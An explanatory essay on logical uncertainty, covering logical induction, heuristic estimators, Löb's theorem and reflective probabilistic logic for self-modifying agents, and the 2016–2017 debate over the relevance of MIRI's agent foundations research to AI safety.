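The algorithm deals with all traders at once by combining them into one. It can list all polynomial-time traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and cutting off programs that overrun. The kth trader on the list starts on day k. For each whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy of this trader with a budget of b dollars, scales down its trades so that it can never lose more than that, and gives it a weight of 2^(−k−b) in the combination.

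If any trader on the list exploited the market, the combination would too, because the other copies can lose at most $2 in total after weighting. But the algorithm sets prices at which the combination gains less than $1, so no trader on the list exploits the market.

### What the prices learn

Every sentence's price converges. If the price of φ kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are also coherent, so they correspond to a probability distribution over the consistent and complete extensions of PA. Demski's prior had already achieved this coherence, so the advance was in how prices behave before the limit.

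Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA can't prove this in general. For each n, PA can still prove that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2, because a proof can trace the program's run. As n grows, the price of that claim on day n approaches $1, even if the program finishes that run much later. Otherwise a trader could keep buying such claims at a discount and wait for them to pay out. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time, however long the proofs are.

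The prices also reflect logical relations between sentences. On day n, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" add up to nearly $1, whichever is true. If Aₙ provably implies Bₙ for every n, the price of Bₙ on day n will eventually be no lower than that of Aₙ, up to an error that shrinks to zero. This answers the paper's own objection, because the prices can reflect these implications long before anyone proves them. However, it does so only for sequences of implications, not for a single suspected implication on a particular day.

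A logical inductor's prices approach the right frequency on pseudorandom sequences. If no trader's strategy can pick out a subsequence of the distant π digits in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten, the price of a 7 on day n approaches 10 cents. The prices for all ten possible digits also add up to nearly $1, so a logical inductor has both properties that had been hard to combine. The price for each particular digit still eventually goes to $0 or $1.

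If PA can neither prove nor refute a sentence, the sentence's limiting price is strictly between $0 and $1. The price of "PA is consistent" therefore does not approach $1, so logical induction, like Demski's prior, does not satisfy Gaifman's condition. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols" does approach $1.

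### Compared with the matrix

Christiano's simplest update takes about n² multiplications for n sentences. The logical induction algorithm searches by brute force for prices that suit an ever-growing set of traders. Its running time depends on the order in which it tries traders and prices, so Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a definite one. They say the algorithm is not for practical use and compare it to Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal method of prediction that has still been useful as a theoretical model. They suggest that a version with a few fast traders and approximate prices might work well in a limited domain, but they did not test one. Users also cannot direct the logical induction algorithm to spend more computation on a chosen question.

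The two approaches also guarantee different things. After each of Christiano's simplest updates the matrix is positive semidefinite, which immediately rules out some errors but doesn't make the probabilities accurate. Logical induction guarantees accuracy in several senses, but only eventually. One could set every price on day 23 to zero and still have a logical inductor, because traders can gain only a finite amount from finitely many bad days. The criterion therefore doesn't determine what to believe about a particular unproved implication on a particular day, which is much the same gap that the paper finds in Christiano's report.

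We also can't compute how long to wait. Suppose a program could give, for each sentence φ and each margin ε, a day after which the price of φ must stay above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. We could then search for a proof of φ while watching its price. If φ is a theorem, we would eventually find the proof. If it isn't, its limiting price is below $1, so for some ε we would eventually see the price below 1 − ε after the day the program gave. Either way we would find out whether φ is a theorem, which no program can do for every sentence of arithmetic.

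Logical induction updates on ψ using the ordinary ratio Pₙ(φ∧ψ)/Pₙ(ψ), capped at 1. The cap is needed because early prices can be incoherent. If φ∧ψ costs 12 cents on day 17 and ψ costs 1 cent, the uncapped ratio is 12. Christiano's simplest rule can also overshoot. In the example at the start of this section, learning φ₁ would raise the probability of φ₂ to about 1.07. But for logical induction, there is a theorem that the capped prices form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom, so the same long-run guarantees apply however bad the early ratios are.

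### Heuristic arguments

Christiano later returned to the question of what to believe about a mathematical statement before having a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from mathematicians' habit of treating two quantities as independent until they see a reason not to.

Counting twin primes is a good example. A number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be about 6,250 pairs of twin primes below a million, but there are 8,169. The estimate is too low partly because n + 2 is odd whenever n is, and correcting for this doubles it. But n and n + 2 are less likely to both avoid being multiples of 3 than independence suggests, which cuts the estimate by a quarter. Similar corrections for all the larger primes bring it to about 8,250. This isn't a proof, and a further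 argument could change the estimate again.

Christiano and colleagues want a general procedure for this, which they call a heuristic estimator. It would revise its estimate of a quantity based on heuristic arguments, rather than by running experiments or drawing random samples. They propose coherence conditions for it and describe a simple version that turns out to be inadequate. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the intuitively valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones.

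The presumption of independence would supply the kind of starting number the pairwise matrix lacks. If two sentences have probabilities 0.3 and 0.5, it gives a probability of 0.15 that both are true, and arguments that the first implies the second would then move that number towards 0.3. This similarity doesn't show that the idea grew out of the 2014 report. Christiano and colleagues say that the principle is not new and that Terence Tao stated it in essentially the same form in 2012.

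A follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), is named after a law of probability which says that a current estimate should equal the average of the estimates one expects to have after learning more. It also contrasts heuristic estimators, which only have to account for the arguments they are given, with Barak's proposal for estimates that seem reasonable to a large class of observers fixed in advance. Logical induction is closer to Barak's approach, since its prices must withstand every polynomial-time trader, and this is a large part of why it is so slow. A heuristic estimator could be much faster, but someone else would have to find the arguments.

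Logical induction itself is still useful as a theoretical model. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, applies it to programs that read each other's source code before playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. One such program, FairBot, cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Christiano and five co-authors proved that two FairBots cooperate. But a FairBot with a limit on proof length can only find a proof within that limit or fail to, while an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence before any proof is available. Levine suggests the price a logical inductor assigns to "the opponent cooperates" as one way to get that confidence. The price would be reliable over a long enough series of opponents, but the logical induction criterion guarantees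 nothing about any single game.

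## What the report has to do with self-modifying agents

FairBot acts only on what it can prove about another program. MIRI's interest in logical uncertainty came partly from a harder case, in which an agent must decide whether to rewrite itself or build a more capable successor.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. It works in a theory T, which includes PA and whose axioms a program can list. The agent is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. It can't decide by working out everything the successor would do. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that the successor would then be no smarter than the agent. The agent has to reason more generally that the successor will act only on proofs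 in T, that whatever T proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be safe.

The problem is the step "whatever T proves is true". For every φ of the form "action b is safe", the agent needs T to prove □φ → φ, where □φ is the sentence "T proves φ". By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ.

To see why, suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, the statement that T does not prove φ. T fails to prove φ exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this kind can do that. The enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ.

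If φ is "0 = 1", a theory that proves □φ → φ also proves 0 = 1. A consistent theory therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true. If the agent's theory T did prove, for every action b, that b is safe whenever T proves it safe, then T would prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones.

The agent could instead reason in a stronger theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* describes how logicians strengthen PA by adding the implications □φ → φ as axioms. An agent that uses T with these axioms added can trust a successor that uses plain T. But that successor can trust only agents that use something weaker than T, so each generation must use a weaker system than the last. An agent that starts with ten layers of added axioms can have only ten generations of successors. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, called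 this the "Löb Problem" and presented an idea of Christiano's for getting around it.

### Probability in place of truth

The idea starts from Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. If it could, one could construct a liar sentence, which is true exactly when it is not true. One standard response is to discuss truth only in a separate, richer language, and another is to leave some sentences neither true nor false. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, which Christiano wrote with Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, objects that the second response would leave a great many useful statements about the system itself undefined, along with the paradoxes. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes this objection.

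Christiano and three co-authors gave sentences probabilities instead. Christiano brought the idea to a week-long MIRI workshop, where the group spent most of its time proving that one version after another could not work. A version that looked as if it might work emerged the day after the workshop was due to end.

They add a symbol P to the language, so that sentences can mention probabilities, and write 'φ' for a number that encodes φ. They then look for a coherent P that gives the axioms probability 1 and obeys a reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

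if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

For example, a reasoner that gives φ probability 0.7 is certain that this probability is between 0.69 and 0.71, and between any closer bounds on either side of 0.7.

Now let G be the sentence "the probability of G is below 1/2".

- If P(G) were below 1/2, the reflection principle would make the reasoner certain that it is below 1/2. That is what G asserts, so P(G) would be 1.
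- If P(G) were above 1/2, the reasoner would be certain that it is above 1/2, and therefore that G is false. P(G) would then be 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so P(G) must be exactly 1/2. The reasoner can't be certain of this, because it would then be certain that G is false. It is certain that P('G') is between 0.499 and 0.501, and likewise for any narrower range around 1/2, but it considers "below 1/2" and "1/2 or above" equally likely. The principle allows this uncertainty because it uses < rather than ≤.

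The proof that such a P exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a generalisation of the Brouwer theorem used in logical induction. For each coherent P, we take the set of all coherent assignments that describe P correctly to within any margin. This set is never empty, because we can always interpret the new symbol as P itself. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that some P belongs to its own set and so describes itself correctly.

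### What the 2013 result left open

This kind of fixed-point theorem gives no method for finding the fixed point, and here no exact method exists, because no program can compute coherent probabilities that assign probability 1 to PA. Yudkowsky said that the Löb problem remained unsolved, and that solving it would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it.

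In the discussion below his post, a reader showed how an agent with these probabilities might still choose badly. Let G now be "the probability of G is below 0.1", so that P(G) = 0.1. Option A pays $10 if G is false and nothing otherwise, so it is worth $9 on average. Option B pays $5. Suppose the agent is already certain that it will choose B. To value A, it has to condition on choosing A, which it gives a probability of zero or effectively zero, and the reflection principle does not constrain its beliefs in that case. It can believe that G would probably be true if it chose A, which makes A look worth less than $5, so it chooses B as it expected to.

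A later result concerns whether a reasoner of this kind can trust another like itself. The forum post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* grew out of work with Christiano and Benja Fallenstein. They had hoped that a reasoner could assign positive probability to its own reflection principle and become more capable by conditioning on it, but this is impossible.

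Let C be the claim that P is coherent, accepts the axioms and obeys the reflection principle. Suppose C is true and P(C) > 0. Let G be a sentence that is true exactly when P('C → G') < 1.

If C held and P('C → G') were below 1, then P would assign probability 1 to the statement that P('C → G') is below 1, and so to G and to C → G, which is a contradiction. C therefore implies that P('C → G') = 1, which makes G false. So C∧G has probability 0, and C → G has probability 1 − P(C), which is below 1. But by the reflection principle, P then assigns probability 1 to the statement that P('C → G') is below 1, and so to G. That gives C∧G the probability P(C) instead of 0.

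P(C) must therefore be 0. A reasoner whose probabilities obey the principle is certain that an exact copy of itself either is incoherent or disobeys the principle, so the problem of trusting successors comes back in a new form. The post leaves open whether a reasoner could believe in some weaker principle.

Another difficulty with probabilities is that new evidence can lower them, whereas a proof remains valid however many axioms one adds. A successor that knows more may therefore reject a conclusion its builder relied on. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which introduces a paper on designs that an agent can pass on to its successors, gives this as a reason there was no probabilistic version. There was no good version for bounded agents either.

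### Where the 2014 report fits

In the 2014 report, Christiano set reflection and truth aside, as MIRI noted, to look at probabilistic reasoning from an algorithmic angle first. Unlike the 2013 reflection principle, the update rule for his pairwise matrix does not make the probabilities accurate about themselves. One could add "the algorithm gives φ₁ a probability below 1/2" to the list of sentences, and almost any probability for it would pass the positive semidefinite test. The report's connection with self-modification is therefore indirect. An agent judging a successor it cannot fully predict is uncertain about what a known program will do, and the report is about that kind of uncertainty in general.

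MIRI's technical agenda, by Soares and Fallenstein, lists four topics under highly reliable agent designs: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. Soares and Fallenstein cite Christiano's report only under logical uncertainty, where they discuss how a limited reasoner can approximate a distribution over complete theories. They consider neither his prior nor Demski's fully satisfactory.

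They concede that studying self-improvement may seem premature without a theory of logical uncertainty, since an agent that reasoned perfectly under such uncertainty would also reason well about its successors. They study it anyway because it is a demanding test. One might use existing methods to verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but not that an AI general will run a whole war as intended. They start with formal logic because people already use it where they need very high confidence, as in autopilot software, and because many of Gödel's obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics.

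### What a logical inductor believes about itself

Logical induction sets probabilities as prices that no efficient trader can exploit. It achieves much of the 2013 paper's goal in a form that a program can compute. Garrabrant and colleagues consider, for each n, the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". They prove that its price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 cents it will fall on. A logical inductor also learns to predict its own current prices, with an error that shrinks to zero.

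Their self-trust theorem is roughly that if a logical inductor conditions on its future probability for φ being above p, its current conditional probability for φ is at least p. For example, it may give φ a low probability today, but conditional on its future probability for φ being above 95%, it gives φ a probability of at least 95%.

The exact statement uses a soft switch S in place of the plain condition "the later price is above p". S is 0 if the later price is at most p, rises steadily just above p, and soon reaches 1. Counting φ as 1 if true and 0 if false, the theorem says that on day n

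E(φ × S) ≥ p × E(S),

up to an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. The later day can be any day f(n) after n, as long as f is reasonably easy to compute.

The switch has to be soft because of paradoxical sentences. Let φ be "my later price will be below 50 cents". If the later price is exactly 50 cents, φ is false, and the inductor should not defer to its future self. If the inductor knows only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it can reasonably give φ a probability of about one half. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent theory from proving that whatever it proves is true, but it does not rule out this more limited trust.

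An agent choosing whether to build a successor would need more than this theorem. Like logical induction's other guarantees, the theorem holds only in the long run, but an agent may have only one chance to avoid building a dangerous successor. The theorem also covers only the same logical inductor's beliefs on a later day, not a different program's beliefs or an agent's goals. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm does not make decisions. So an agent built on it would still need a way to evaluate actions that it is nearly sure it won't take, which was the difficulty with options A and B.

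### Does any of this matter for AI safety?

In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess three MIRI papers before deciding on a grant. One of these papers, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, implemented a tower of trust in HOL, a logic that mathematicians and engineers use for computer-checked proofs. A system built this way can check a new version of itself, which can check the next, for any number of versions chosen in advance. Allowing more versions requires stronger assumptions that very large infinite sets exist.

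Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes a favourable external review of this work. The reviewer knew of no earlier system that could support such towers to arbitrary depth in a general-purpose logic on a computer, and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. But the paper had no worked example of a program that updates itself.

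Open Philanthropy's two internal reviewers doubted that the problem would arise in practice. One thought probabilistic reasoners could judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use, and cited Christiano in support. The other expected AI systems to rely mainly on heuristics, and suggested that a finite tower would be enough if anyone built an agent that relied on proofs.

Christiano gave his reasons in an essay on Arbital, *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. He considered an agent that shares our values and estimates every quantity as well as we do. How much good a proposed successor would do is one of those quantities, so the agent will not predictably overrate or underrate it. He therefore expected researchers to solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or to be able to leave it safely to such an AI.

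One objection is that an agent making a long series of changes to itself must be nearly certain about each one. Christiano replied that the series would be short. Ten changes that each improve efficiency by 30% already multiply it by more than 13, and by then the improved system can redo the earlier design work. Older versions can also watch newer ones operate. Another objection is that an AI that lacks some valid form of reasoning might reject it forever and build successors that reject it too. Christiano thought that a good predictor would adopt any form of reasoning that made its predictions more accurate. He noted that people have no axiom of self-trust and treat their own judgement as evidence, much as they treat the views of wise peers.

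His argument assumes an agent that already estimates well under logical uncertainty. He agreed that nobody understood how such reasoning works in general, and he conceded that self-reference might be a productive test problem for it. But he doubted that safety depended on solving the problem early.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, accepted some of this. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016), he wrote that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably escape the problem. MIRI used logic because logic already had good tools for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7", which made it the simplest formal setting for studying limited reasoners. Soares was less willing to rely on heuristics, arguing that if they approximate a method that fails when it reasons about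 itself, they will probably fail too. He thought finite towers treated only a symptom, and MIRI had tried a modular design, which the other reviewer also suggested, without success.

Soares attributed most of the disagreement to two other questions: how hard it is to align a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research can change what kind of AI is built first. These questions are hard to settle by reviewing papers, which helps explain why the reviews changed few minds.

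In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's technical safety work, agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, but he knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a working AI system. He gave about a 20% chance that this kind of research would significantly help people build aligned AI if it matured while little other alignment work was done. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other approaches, especially training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. His estimate drew heavily on Christiano's later work, so it is not independent of Christiano's views.

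MIRI has since shifted its main effort from technical research to public communication and policy, and its agent foundations team left in 2024.
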